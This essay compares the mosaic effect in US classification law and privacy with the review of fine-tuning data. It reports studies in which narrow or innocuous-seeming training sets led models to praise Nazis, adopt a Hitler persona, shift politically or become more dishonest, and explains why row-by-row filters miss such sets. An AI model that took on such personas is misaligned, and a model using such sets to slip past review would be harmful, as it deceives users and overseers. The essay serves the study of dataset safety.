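# The mosaic effect in classified information and privacy, compared with the review of fine-tuning data

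## Harmless training examples, harmful training sets, and the comparison with secrets and identities

The mosaic effect occurs when items that are harmless individually reveal something sensitive in combination. The idea comes from American intelligence work and national security law, where officials worried that an adversary could piece together a secret from unclassified fragments. Privacy researchers later applied it to personal data, because a few ordinary attributes can together identify one person. Developers of language models now have a problem that at least looks similar. Each example in a training set can pass review individually, but a model trained on all of them can still develop opinions or habits that no single example contains.

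How similar the two problems are is still an open question. Governments and statistical agencies have argued for decades about how to judge collections of individually harmless items. If training data poses the same problem, developers can learn from their rules and mistakes.

### Fine-tuning and the review of examples

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous body of general text, a stage called pretraining, and then shapes it into an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of examples. Each example usually pairs a question with the answer the model should learn to give, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that answer more probable. A company might fine-tune a model on a few hundred answers from its personnel department, hoping that the model's answers will match its policies and tone. The base model here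 is the model before the fine-tuning in question. GPT-4.1 is already a finished assistant when OpenAI sells access to it, but it is the base model when a customer fine-tunes it.

Much fine-tuning happens on the provider's servers. The customer uploads a file of examples, which the provider screens before training. A common screening tool is a moderation classifier, a model that scores text for several kinds of objectionable content, such as hate or violence. The provider removes examples that score above a threshold. Each score depends on one example alone, so a classifier used this way cannot detect that two hundred examples share the same slant. Judging each example by itself is called item-level review. Human readers also do item-level review when they check whether each answer in the file is accurate and decent.

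Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour beyond the intended task. One way to think about this is through personas, the consistent characters, identities or outlooks that a model's answers express. *The persona selection model*, a post about assistants such as Claude, compares language models to actors or authors, who can voice many characters. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case of a persona turning harmful. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In related experiments by OpenAI, affected models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

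Every answer in the insecure-code examples, though, contained a security hole, and a competent reviewer could have rejected it. The comparison with the mosaic effect becomes interesting only when each example is harmless on its own.

### Two hundred economics questions

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tried to build such a case. They wrote 200 technical economics questions. A typical one is "What determines the optimal tax base for revenue collection?" Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 then answered each question three times in a single call, once from a right-leaning school of economics, once from a left-leaning school, and once as a balanced textbook would. They instructed the model to use dry academic prose throughout and to avoid parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moralising about fairness or freedom.

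The right-leaning answer to the tax question focuses on the efficiency costs of taxing capital and favors taxing consumption. The left-leaning answer emphasizes how concentrated wealth is and favors broad progressive taxation. Respectable economists hold both positions. A reader who knows the field could probably tell which way each answer leans, but would have no grounds for calling either one harmful.

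The researchers read every answer for accuracy and relevance, ran keyword filters over the files, and submitted them to OpenAI's moderation check. Every file passed, but so did a file of deliberately false food-safety advice from another part of the study, so a pass does not establish much. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of 200 answers, going through the set four times. Each training file contained only questions and answers, with no description of the perspective behind them.

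To find out what had changed, Graham and colleagues put about 500 questions to the models. Ten categories were ideological, such as criminal justice and the environment, and eight were everyday matters such as food or leisure. A further group served as a negative control, with questions like whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, where politics ought to make no difference. GPT-4.1 acted as judge and scored the political lean of each answer, on a scale that runs from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left) after rescaling. The measure of interest is a simple difference:

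shift = mean score of the fine-tuned model − mean score of the base model

A negative shift is therefore a move to the right. The right-leaning set produced an average shift of −0.186 on topics absent from the training data, and the left-leaning set produced one of +0.168. Unmodified GPT-4.1 scores about 0.58 on the ideological categories, so the two models end up near 0.4 and 0.75. The shifts were −0.31 and +0.18 on criminal justice, and −0.02 and +0.05 on the negative control. The models' scores on a standard test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original, so general damage to the model is not a good explanation for the shifts.

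The judge is itself a language model, which is a reason to doubt its judgments. Judges from three other providers reproduced the pattern almost exactly, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Graham and colleagues also used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, which need no judge, and measured how much closer the model's answers were to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was 0.047 closer to Democrats. Right-leaning training cut that gap to 0.008, and left-leaning training raised it to 0.072. These shifts are small, but their directions agree with the main result.

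The balanced set is the most important control because it keeps the subject, the dry style and the training procedure but removes the slant. On everyday topics, the balanced model stayed within about 0.01 of the base model. Elsewhere it drifted to the right, which makes the right-leaning result harder to interpret. On the Political Compass, a public questionnaire whose economic axis runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), GPT-4.1 moved from −8.38 to −4.00 after right-leaning training and to −3.50 after balanced training. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma-3, an open model from Google, the right-leaning set gave −0.039 and the balanced set −0.060. Some of the rightward movement seems to come from economics as a subject, or from its prose, regardless of what the answers argue. The left-leaning result is easier to interpret because the slant had to overcome this rightward drift.

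The most alarming outputs call for similar caution. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model produced the argument that redistributing power usually takes violence or the threat of it. The right-trained model gave answers about race that the base model would not give. On 85 prompts meant to draw out extreme right-wing views, the base model scored 0.14 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the right-trained model scored 0.40. The balanced model scored 0.29, so more than half of the increase appeared without any slant in the data.

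To test how much of the lean GPT-4.1 already associated with this kind of economics, the researchers put five of the training examples into a prompt for the unmodified model and told it to continue in the same style and with the same values on all topics. With the left-leaning examples, prompting shifted the model about as much as training did on criminal justice (+0.19 against +0.18) and somewhat less on most other subjects. With the right-leaning examples, the prompted model moved right on economics but 0.11 to the left on criminal justice, where the trained model had moved 0.31 to the right. A prompt is therefore a quick way to preview what training will do, but the preview is sometimes misleading.

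Two partisan sets of answers to 200 questions about optimal taxation are not realistic training data for a deployed model, but the study also tested more ordinary material. Sixty-two questions on business and finance, including pricing strategy, gave shifts of −0.135 and +0.131. Fifty answers in the voice of a personnel consultant with a strong interest in diversity gave +0.152. The study also used human-written explainers published by American think tanks. OpenAI's moderation classifier, applied to each row separately, removed 4 of the 263 rows. After some further tidying, the remaining rows still shifted the model by −0.07 (right-leaning think tanks) and +0.11 (left-leaning ones). Because this material is openly political, it is weaker evidence that effects spread in surprising ways, but it does show what row-by-row filtering leaves in place.

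Mixing in an equal number of generic assistant examples reduced the ideological shift in both models, but unevenly. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning one kept a significant shift in only two of the ten categories.

### How far a slant travels

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found limits to how far the effects of fine-tuning spread. The researchers fine-tuned models on liberal and conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a task that measures gender bias. The ideological shift shrank as the subject of the test moved further in meaning from the training data, though it still affected behaviour on the bias task. Training on made-up documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis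 spread less. It changed the models' sentiment on those subjects but did not affect their responses to tangential questions or practical tasks. The economics study also found a broad but uneven effect, ranging from −0.31 on criminal justice to −0.05 on leisure for the right-trained model, so the two studies are compatible.

Training on a cultural signal also does not always produce the politics one would guess. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained a model to prefer either coastal or Southern sports teams, expecting the coastal version to be liberal and the Southern version conservative. Both versions' political answers differed considerably from the base model's, but they usually resembled each other and had no clear lean.

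The phenomenon also occurs outside politics. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for training sets that read like ordinary material but make some unwanted behaviour more common, and found 6,575 across eight behaviours. They also point to a commercial case, in which a business-skills dataset made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

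In the example closest to a mosaic, researchers reported in December 2025 that harmless biographical facts, each true of many people and all true of Adolf Hitler, could together give a model his persona. Dubiński and colleagues write that the training set held 90 such questions and answers among 3,000 ordinary ones, and that a distinctive formatting instruction activated the persona. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found the persona less coherent than this suggests, since the model was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

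### Secrets, identities and training sets

Photographs of the Natanz uranium enrichment plant in Iran produced a mosaic in the original sense. The pictures, taken during a presidential visit in 2008, happened to include control-room screens, and outside researchers used them to work out how the plant had arranged its equipment. The security expert Ralph Langner matched what the screens showed to a structure in the code of Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at the plant. The publicity photographs revealed valuable information to people who had the right material to compare them with.

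The privacy version works similarly. Suppose a hospital releases records without names but leaves in each patient's postcode, date of birth and sex. Very few people share all three, even though many share any one of them. Someone with a second list that links the same details to names, such as an electoral roll, can therefore put names back on the records, as re-identification studies have done with real data. The second list is auxiliary information, which means anything a reader already knows or can obtain elsewhere and can combine with a release.

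| | Secrets | Identities | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items | Unclassified facts | Attributes in a record without a name | Training examples that each pass review |
| Who combines them | An analyst with outside knowledge | Anyone holding a second list that includes names | The training process, working on a model that already has associations from pretraining |
| What results | The analyst learns the secret | The record has a name again | The model behaves differently, including on topics the examples never mention |
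| Who is harmed | The state, and people who rely on the secret | The person in the record | The model's users, people its answers affect, and a developer who wanted only the narrow task |

The biographical set fits this table better than the economics set does. Each biographical fact is true of many people, but together the facts point to one person, as postcode, birth date and sex do. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses the same method in prompts, with 16 facts for each of 44 characters, and also attributes the signal to the cumulative pattern. The economics answers differ because each already leans a little, and two hundred of them repeat the same faint signal. The signal builds more by repetition than by combination, so it is easier to argue that a sharper reviewer should have caught the lean in the first row.

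Pretraining plays roughly the same role as auxiliary information. A dry answer about consumption taxes doesn't mention policing, so the link between them has to come from what GPT-4.1 learned in pretraining. The comparison is weakest in the row on results, because with secrets and identities a person learns something, whereas with fine-tuning the model changes.

Few published works make this comparison, and none appears to apply the mosaic effect by name to fine-tuning data. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) came close when it warned that models might one day triangulate data to reveal a military strategy or a business secret, but this is the familiar concern about disclosure, with a model as the analyst instead of a person. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a privacy paper about what others can infer from people's public traces, cites work on mosaic theory alongside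 work on inference by language models. The closest statement is Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the work on emergent misalignment. According to the summary, filtering each example for obviously harmful content is not enough, because a model can combine benign clues with knowledge from pretraining and infer a whole character. The summary does not mention classification or privacy.

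Defenders of item-level review hold that if a whole is harmful, somebody misjudged a part. The older fields have developed four other approaches. The first is to judge the collection itself, as the American executive order on classification does in its test for compilations of unclassified items. The second is to measure how far the items in combination narrow down the possibilities. This is the purpose of k-anonymity, the property that every record shares its identifying attributes with at least k−1 others. The third is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output of a computation, so that protection does not depend on guessing what readers already know. The fourth is to test the result, by paying someone to attack a release before it goes out or by fine-tuning a trial model and examining its behavior.

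## The case for judging each item: if the whole is harmful, some part was misjudged

On the item-level view, a collection doesn't need its own review. If a set of cleared documents reveals a secret, the remedy is to find the misjudged document and rewrite the guidance so that the next reviewer doesn't repeat the mistake.

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, defended this position at length in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), a report for the US Department of Energy. The argument appeared again as a chapter of the same title in the second volume of Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (1993).

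Quist's rule is narrower than it first seems. It applies only to compilations, which Quist defines as orderly arrangements of existing materials from many sources, and only if the compiler has added nothing of substance. A clerk could make such a compilation, for example a table of highway distances between all the cities in a state. When experts pick out the reliable figures and discard the rest, as the editors of a chemistry handbook do, the result also contains their judgment, and the rule no longer applies. Quist also excludes what classifiers call association, where a harmless fact becomes sensitive because of its link to something else. For example, an ordinary component may need protection once a document connects it to a secret project. Much of what people mean by the mosaic effect is association, so the rule doesn't cover it.

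### The keystone principle

The argument starts from a Department of Energy rule that classifiers sometimes call the keystone principle, which forbids dividing classified nuclear information so finely that all the pieces, including their context, are unclassified. Quist compares this to cutting a secret photograph into a jigsaw, where at least one piece must stay secret so that the others never complete the picture. So if every piece is truly unclassified, no arrangement of them can reveal a secret.

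Because of the word "truly", the keystone principle is an instruction to the people who label the pieces, not a description of how information behaves. If they follow it perfectly, compilations of unclassified items are safe, but only because "unclassified" now means "safe in any combination". When a compilation reveals something, Quist can always reply that a classifier made an error, and no example could refute that.

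The principle is more useful as advice about where to correct the error. The Department of Defense sometimes classified lists of unclassified project titles because the lists revealed trends in secret research. Quist argues that if the trends need protection, the department should classify the individual titles. Otherwise, anyone can collect them and see the trends.

The idea dates back to at least 1958, when the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, wrote in a bulletin: "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." The bulletin added that if a subject as a whole was classified, some of the data within it had to be classified too.

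The Commission's 1959 bulletin conceded that apparently unclassified data can reveal a secret in combination, either by association or by showing a significant quantity or rate. For example, a single shipping record may show too little material to matter, while a large number of them reveal the total. The Commission's remedy was to classify enough individual records that nobody could piece together the secret from the rest.

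Quist considers this consistent with the rule, though arguably it only just is. Suppose nine of the year's twelve monthly records are enough for a good estimate of annual output. The Commission then has to classify at least four, but nothing in the March record sets it apart from the April one. The reviewer has to consider all twelve to know how many to withhold, and only then classifies individual records. The Commission had not always worked this way. In a 1950 letter, it told a contractor to give a file of Secret documents Top Secret protection if their combined contents allowed an accurate estimate of something Top Secret. Quist cites the letter as an example of improper classification.

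In 1956, a committee chaired by Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, made a blunter version of the argument to the Department of Defense. Its other four members were retired senior officers. Coolidge, Fechteler and colleagues (1956) concluded that the department withheld too much and leaked too much. They attributed some of the excess secrecy to "the attempt to do the impossible", meaning to keep secret what the department could no longer withhold. Their examples included compilations of unclassified data and the appearance of a test aircraft that the manufacturer has to roll out next to a public highway. They accepted that a compilation could help an enemy, but thought it would probably save only some time and effort. They recommended that the department stop classifying such compilations, and noted that it would need an additional system to track what it had already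 made public.

This appeal to futility applies less well to training data than the rest of the case does. An enemy who can collect the items will learn the secret even if the government classifies the list, but a developer who declines to train on a file prevents that file from changing its own model.

### Do the zeros add up to zero?

Quist also has an arithmetical argument. American classification has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which correspond to damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage. Quist treats these as rough quantities and gives a Confidential item a damage of 1, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. An unclassified item does no damage, by definition, so its value is 0. However many unclassified items someone compiles, the sum stays the same:

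damage of the set = 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0

Under the same arithmetic, damage accumulates when the items are not zeros. A hundred different Confidential items add up to 100, so a document that contains them should be Secret. Quist thinks this rule is sound in theory but probably unworkable. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and learn something Secret that neither report contained.

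The argument about unclassified items assumes that each one does exactly zero damage and that damages add up, and neither assumption is safe. "Unclassified" means that officials don't reasonably expect a release to cause damage, so an item could still have a damage of, say, 0.01. Five hundred such items would add up to 5, well above the value of a Confidential item. The economics answers in the experiment by Graham and colleagues seem similar. If the right-leaning shift of −0.186 were divided evenly among the 200 answers, each would account for less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small for a reviewer who scores one answer at a time to see.

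The assumption about adding is weaker still, and Quist partly concedes this in a footnote. Disclosing a hundred codes that all open the same computer system does little more damage than disclosing one, so a list of them should not be classified at a higher level than a single code. The total damage can also exceed the sum of the damage from each item, when the items complete one another. A thief who learns one digit of a four-digit safe code still has 1,000 codes to try, but a thief who learns all four can open the safe. The biographical facts that together gave a model Hitler's persona seem to work this way.

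In another footnote, Quist acknowledges a problem that can arise when classifiers weigh the benefits of release as well as the risks. Suppose ten reports each carry a risk of 1 and all offer the same benefit, worth 3. Each report is worth releasing on its own, but if the government releases all ten, the risks add up to 10 while the benefit stays at 3, because readers gain the same thing from every report. Quist replies that the other arguments for the rule still hold, which is true, but the arithmetical one fails here because each decision was correct and the combined result is still bad.

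### Five hundred missile silos

Quist's chapter discusses a puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith. If the location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but a list of all 500 locations is classified, should a list of 23 be classified, or a list of 498 or 499?

If someone builds the list one silo at a time, every addition is an unclassified fact. The list starts out unclassified and ends up secret, so adding a single harmless location must at some step make it secret. Under a literal reading of the rule, that happens only when the last location is added, so anyone may publish 499 locations, and the rule protects almost nothing. If the list becomes secret earlier, say at the 23rd location, someone has to explain why publishing 22 was acceptable.

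Real guidance for secure communications equipment had this problem. Individual inventory reports were unclassified, but a "substantially complete" list for a facility was classified. Quist asks whether that means 75%, 85%, 95% or 99%. The guidance also left the choice to classifiers who are authorized only to apply existing decisions, and choosing a percentage amounts to making a new one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead treated completeness as an additional fact that officials may classify. Quist cites this in support of the rule, though completeness is a property of the list, not of any item on it.

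Quist treats such difficulties as a reason to stop classifying lists. But the keystone principle is also hard to apply to the silos. It requires some of the individual locations to be secret if the full list is, and the silos are as interchangeable as the shipping records. Withholding one location would still reveal nearly the whole list, while withholding 400 would make a silo's location normally secret, which contradicts the puzzle's premise. The item-level view in effect rejects the terms of the puzzle, because it holds that either the locations are secret or the list is public.

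That position is coherent, and it is clearly right when anyone can ask for the locations one by one. But it can force the government to either hide facts that are harmless by themselves or publish a list that helps an enemy. A blurred boundary also doesn't prove that there is no difference between the two sides. For example, some people are bald, even though nobody can say which lost hair made them so.

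### A reader who knows everything already released

Saying that a reviewer misjudged an item requires a standard for judging it correctly. Under Quist's demanding standard, the reviewer must assume that the recipient is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related information already released as unclassified. When judging the 499th silo, the reviewer would therefore assume that the recipient already knows about the other 498.

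This changes the arithmetic. Write D for the damage that a body of released information does in the hands of such an expert. The reviewer's question about a new item is how much D rises:

added damage = D(everything released so far, plus the new item) − D(everything released so far)

The sum of these differences from the first release to the last is the damage done by the whole collection, because the intermediate terms cancel. So if every difference is exactly zero, the collection is harmless too, even when items interact. Quist's conclusion therefore holds if harm is measured this way, but the reviewer then has to know how much damage the entire released collection does with and without the new item, which item-level review was supposed to make unnecessary.

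This is arguably item-level review only in form, because the reviewer decides on one item at a time but judges the whole collection. The order of release also matters. A silo's location might pass if it came up third and fail if it came up four-hundredth, so the "misjudged" item is the one that arrived too late. The imaginary expert also knows only what is already public. A reviewer who clears the third location cannot take it back after learning that the other 497 will be released too.

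Quist suspects that a narrow kind of item-level review created the demand for rules on compilations. The Department of Defense required its staff to mark the classification of each paragraph separately. The Department of Energy did not do this for nuclear documents, partly because a paragraph's sensitivity depends on the paragraphs around it. Quist suggests that Defense reviewers overlooked such connections and then needed a theory of compilations to correct their errors. Quist admits that this is an oversimplification, but the suggestion is notable because Quist defends the keystone principle.

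The Department of Energy no longer holds the strict version of this view. Under its current regulations (eCFR), a large number of often similar unclassified pieces of information may merit classification together if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. The executive order on classification has a comparable test. The department never marks a document classified this way portion by portion, presumably because no single portion contains the secret.

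For fine-tuning, the equivalent of Quist's expert would know every other example in the file and everything the base model associates with them from pretraining. No human reader knows nearly that much. Ye and colleagues tried to approximate such an expert with a judge model that reads the whole dataset and predicts how training on it will change behaviour.

Quist's rule is also hard to use to clear a training file, because it covers only compilations to which the compiler added nothing. Somebody usually chooses the examples in a fine-tuning set or tells a model how to write them. The economics answers lean the same way because the researchers asked for one school of thought, and the biographical facts all fit Hitler because somebody picked facts that do. By Quist's definition, these are probably compilations with added value. The trade-secret law that Quist cites in support makes the same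 distinction. A court held that a combination of entirely public components can be a secret as long as the combination is unique. A year of customer-service conversations that a company exports without selection would be closer to what the rule covers.

### Looking for the responsible examples

If a reviewer misjudged some part of a harmful training set, it should be possible to find that part. Data attribution tries to do this by estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Many methods build on the influence function, which estimates how the behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

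influence of example m ≈ −(∇φ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇ℓₘ)

Here φ measures the behaviour, such as a tendency to give harmful answers, and ∇φ is the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that would increase it most. The term ∇ℓₘ is the direction that would most increase the model's error on example m. Training moves the opposite way, which is why there is a minus sign. H describes the curvature of the training error and corrects for some changes to the model being easier to make than others. An example scores high if learning it pushes the model towards the behaviour.

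In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied such methods to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models, mainly the open model OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, counting answers below 3 as misaligned. To check the influence scores, they removed the training examples with the highest or lowest scores and trained again, with 12 runs for each condition.

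| Career-advice examples used | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 | about 45% |
| A random 20% removed | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |

So the examples do differ, as the item-level view would predict. But the view also requires that removing the worst examples prevent the harm, just as withholding the key piece protects the picture in Quist's jigsaw. When the researchers removed the 1,180 worst examples, roughly nine-tenths of the misalignment remained.

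A small part of the set can still be enough to cause misalignment. Paulo and colleagues found that about 1% of the data, or 59 examples, did not produce much misalignment in a single pass, while 5%, or 295 examples, produced about as much as the full set. The amount needed depends on which examples are picked and how often the model sees them. One selection of 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another gave only 20%. When the researchers repeated the most influential 1% to keep the amount of training constant, they recovered most of the effect.

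They also split the ranked data into ten equal groups and trained on each separately. Misalignment generally rose with influence across the whole range, which suggests that many examples contributed to varying degrees, rather than a few causing all the harm. One of the ten most influential career answers advised someone with an employment gap to claim to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced training. A tired reviewer might well approve the second answer, yet training on low-influence examples still produced a misaligned model.

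The rankings of which examples mattered differed between models, which further weakens the idea that the fault lies in the example. For the car advice, most pairs of models produced rankings that correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education some correlations were negative. Different training runs of the same model agreed much better, at 0.75 to 0.85. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but these qualities explained only part of the ranking. An item-level reviewer who wanted to remove the most influential examples would need to know which model would be trained on them.

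*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the first study, is more encouraging for item-level review. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on sets in which half the examples were benign and half were misaligned, drawn from extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty school mathematics. Their method scores each example by how much it strengthens a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", rather than by how much it raises the likelihood of one particular answer. Filtering out the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, training on the full set gave an evil score near 1 out of 100, and training on the selected examples gave a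 score roughly ten times as high.

Kowal and colleagues also tested ordinary material, a public collection of human-written assistant conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a base model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that a simple filter rated safest gave the same conversational ability but an evil score of 0.8. This result fits the case for item-level review, though the evil scores are all very low, and some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

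Neither study directly addresses sets of harmless-looking examples. WildGuard, a standard safety classifier, labelled all the bad advice in the first study unsafe, and half of each synthetic set in the second was deliberately bad. A defender of item-level review can fairly say that a competent reviewer would have rejected these examples. Influence scores are also poorly suited to detecting a mosaic effect because they rate each example separately. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal interactions between types of example. Ninety biographical facts could each receive a low score and still have a large effect together.

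A more direct test would be to rank the 200 economics answers by their estimated influence on the political shift and retrain without the top ten. If most of the shift disappeared, reviewers had missed something in those ten. If it shrank by about a twentieth, no particular answers would be responsible.

### Why item-level review is hard to give up

Even someone who rejects Quist's theory has good reasons to review items one at a time, including that it takes little work. A file of 200 examples needs only 200 decisions, while its 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations are too many for anyone to check. Automated scoring is faster still. The simplest filter that Kowal and colleagues tested compares each example with the "evil" direction in the model before fine-tuning, and it processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds. The standard influence function took over 19 minutes, not counting a computationally intensive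 preliminary calculation.

Judging each item can also be more consistent than applying a phrase like "substantially complete", because an answer about consumption taxes gets the same verdict in every file. But this consistency isn't automatic. Coolidge and colleagues found that hundreds of thousands of people were applying vague criteria to defence information, and that two reasonable people with equal knowledge could disagree about the same item. They recommended guides with typical examples for each level of classification. Such guides are much easier to write for items than for collections.

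The best practical reason to judge each item may be that people can appeal. Under Department of Energy regulations, staff with access to nuclear information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge classifications they think are wrong. The agency must give an initial response within 60 days and may not punish the employee. A customer whose training file fails item-level review could appeal in a similar way, since the provider can point to a specific row and the customer can defend, rewrite or drop it. If the provider instead says that 200 individually acceptable answers are unacceptable together, the customer has no particular answer to defend, and the provider may not be able to say how many must be removed.

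## The case for judging the collection: classification by compilation and the mosaic theory in court

American classification rules let officials keep a collection secret even when every item in it is unclassified. Defenders of this practice argue that each item can be correctly judged unclassified, because a secret can consist of a relationship between items that appears only in the set. Officials who classify a set on this ground are supposed to know what the relationship is, and much of the argument in court has been about how strictly judges should enforce that requirement.

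### Trivial facts and informed readers

Government lawyers still rely on the language of two appeals-court opinions from the 1970s. *United States v. Marchetti* (1972) concerned a former CIA officer whose writings the agency wanted to review before publication. The court reasoned that the importance of one item often depends on knowledge of many others, so a fact that looks trivial to the uninformed "may appear of great moment" to someone who can put it in context. The mosaic metaphor comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a suit by opponents of the Vietnam War over government interception of their messages. The court wrote that foreign intelligence gathering is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work, because analysts fit together thousands of innocuous pieces. *Classification of Compilations of Information* quotes both passages, though Quist opposes most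 of the ways officials have used them.

The argument depends more on what the reader knows than on what the document says. A judge who sees no harm in a list of names may lack the background knowledge of a foreign analyst, so the judge's reaction proves little about what the analyst could do with the list. This is a fair point, and Quist's imaginary expert reader is based on the same idea. But officials can also use it to answer almost any objection.

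The FBI tried to demonstrate the danger with a test called Operation Mosaic, which its director, William Webster, described in a 1982 article. The judges in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019) summarized his account. Webster was concerned with the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. Innocuous records released under the Act could be combined with records released at another time, or with what the requester personally knew, to expose sensitive FBI sources. For example, someone who attended a meeting of six people might work out from a bland summary of it which of the other five had been talking to the FBI.

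Operation Mosaic is not strong evidence, because the FBI ran it and had an interest in the result. The Department of Justice's summary of *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), an earlier ruling in the same dispute, describes the operation as a "research and public relations effort" of the mid-to-late 1970s.

The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act distinguishes classification by compilation from the mosaic theory. Classification by compilation concerns the government's own items taken together, while the mosaic theory concerns what someone could learn by combining a government item with public information. An agency that relies on the mosaic theory can therefore withhold a single unremarkable fact because outsiders already have the related information. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), for example, the court accepted that a detail of no obvious importance could help someone identify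 a covert transaction when combined with other small leads.

Fine-tuning data can raise both the compilation problem and the mosaic problem. The economics answers resemble a compilation because they repeat the same slant. The biographical facts about Hitler are closer to a mosaic because their effect also depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

### The test in Executive Order 13526

The current rule on compilations is in section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), among the order's limits on classification. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

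The structure is easier to see in symbols. Let R(S) be everything a reader can conclude from a set of items S. Officials may classify the items x₁ to xₙ together only if there is some conclusion c such that:

- c ∈ R({x₁, …, xₙ}), meaning that the whole set reveals it
- c ∉ R({xᵢ}) for every i, meaning that no single item reveals it
- c would merit classification by itself

To merit classification, the conclusion c must meet the order's other requirements. It must concern one of eight subjects, such as military plans or intelligence sources. An official must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The official may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, or to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment. A vague worry that a thousand harmless records might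 reveal something when combined doesn't meet this standard, because the official has no c to assess.

The test does not depend on the number of items, n. Two items can qualify if together they reveal a secret, and a list of ten thousand does not qualify just because it is long. This helps with the puzzle of the 500 missile silos. If officials say only that the list is too long, they cannot choose between 23 locations and 499. If they say that the list reveals, for example, which region an enemy would have to strike first, an expert can judge whether 23 locations reveal that too. Experts may still disagree about borderline cases, but they will be disagreeing about whether the locations reveal a specific fact.

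The order doesn't specify who the reader is, which leaves a gap in the test. R(S) is larger for a nuclear engineer than for a newspaper reader, and larger still for someone with a file of earlier releases. An official who imagines a well-informed enough adversary can argue that almost any set reveals almost anything. But the official might then have to admit that such an adversary could draw the same conclusion from one item.

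Quist and the order agree that officials may classify associations. Quist denies only that merely gathering items creates one, and the order also requires an association or relationship before anyone classifies a compilation. They mainly disagree about conclusions that follow from the gathering itself, such as the annual total a reader gets by adding up monthly shipping records. Quist would withhold some of the records. Under the order, officials could arguably publish each record and classify the full series, although anyone who collected the records could still add them up.

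### Applying the test

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, turned the rule into questions for inspectors. Its checklist, *Methodology for Determining Appropriateness of an Original Classification Decision*, dates from the previous executive order, which had the same wording on compilations. Inspectors ask whether the compilation reveals an additional association that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. They also ask whether an official with original classification authority, the power to decide that something is secret in the first place, made the determination.

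The question about authority addresses Quist's complaint that guidance about "substantially complete" lists left such decisions to people without that authority. The checklist ends by claiming that an inspector can settle everything with a simple document review and some follow-up questions, which seems optimistic for compilations. An inspector can easily confirm that an official named a relationship, but has to study the whole set to confirm that the relationship exists.

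The Navy's guidance was looser. In July 2008, the Federation of American Scientists reported, the Chief of Naval Operations told officials in a dozen instructions to consider classification by compilation when they updated their guides. The stated reason was the large volume of data on Navy networks and websites. A large volume makes a revealing combination more likely, so it is a sensible reason to look for one, but it doesn't show that any particular combination reveals anything. The Federation commented that classification by compilation lends itself to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

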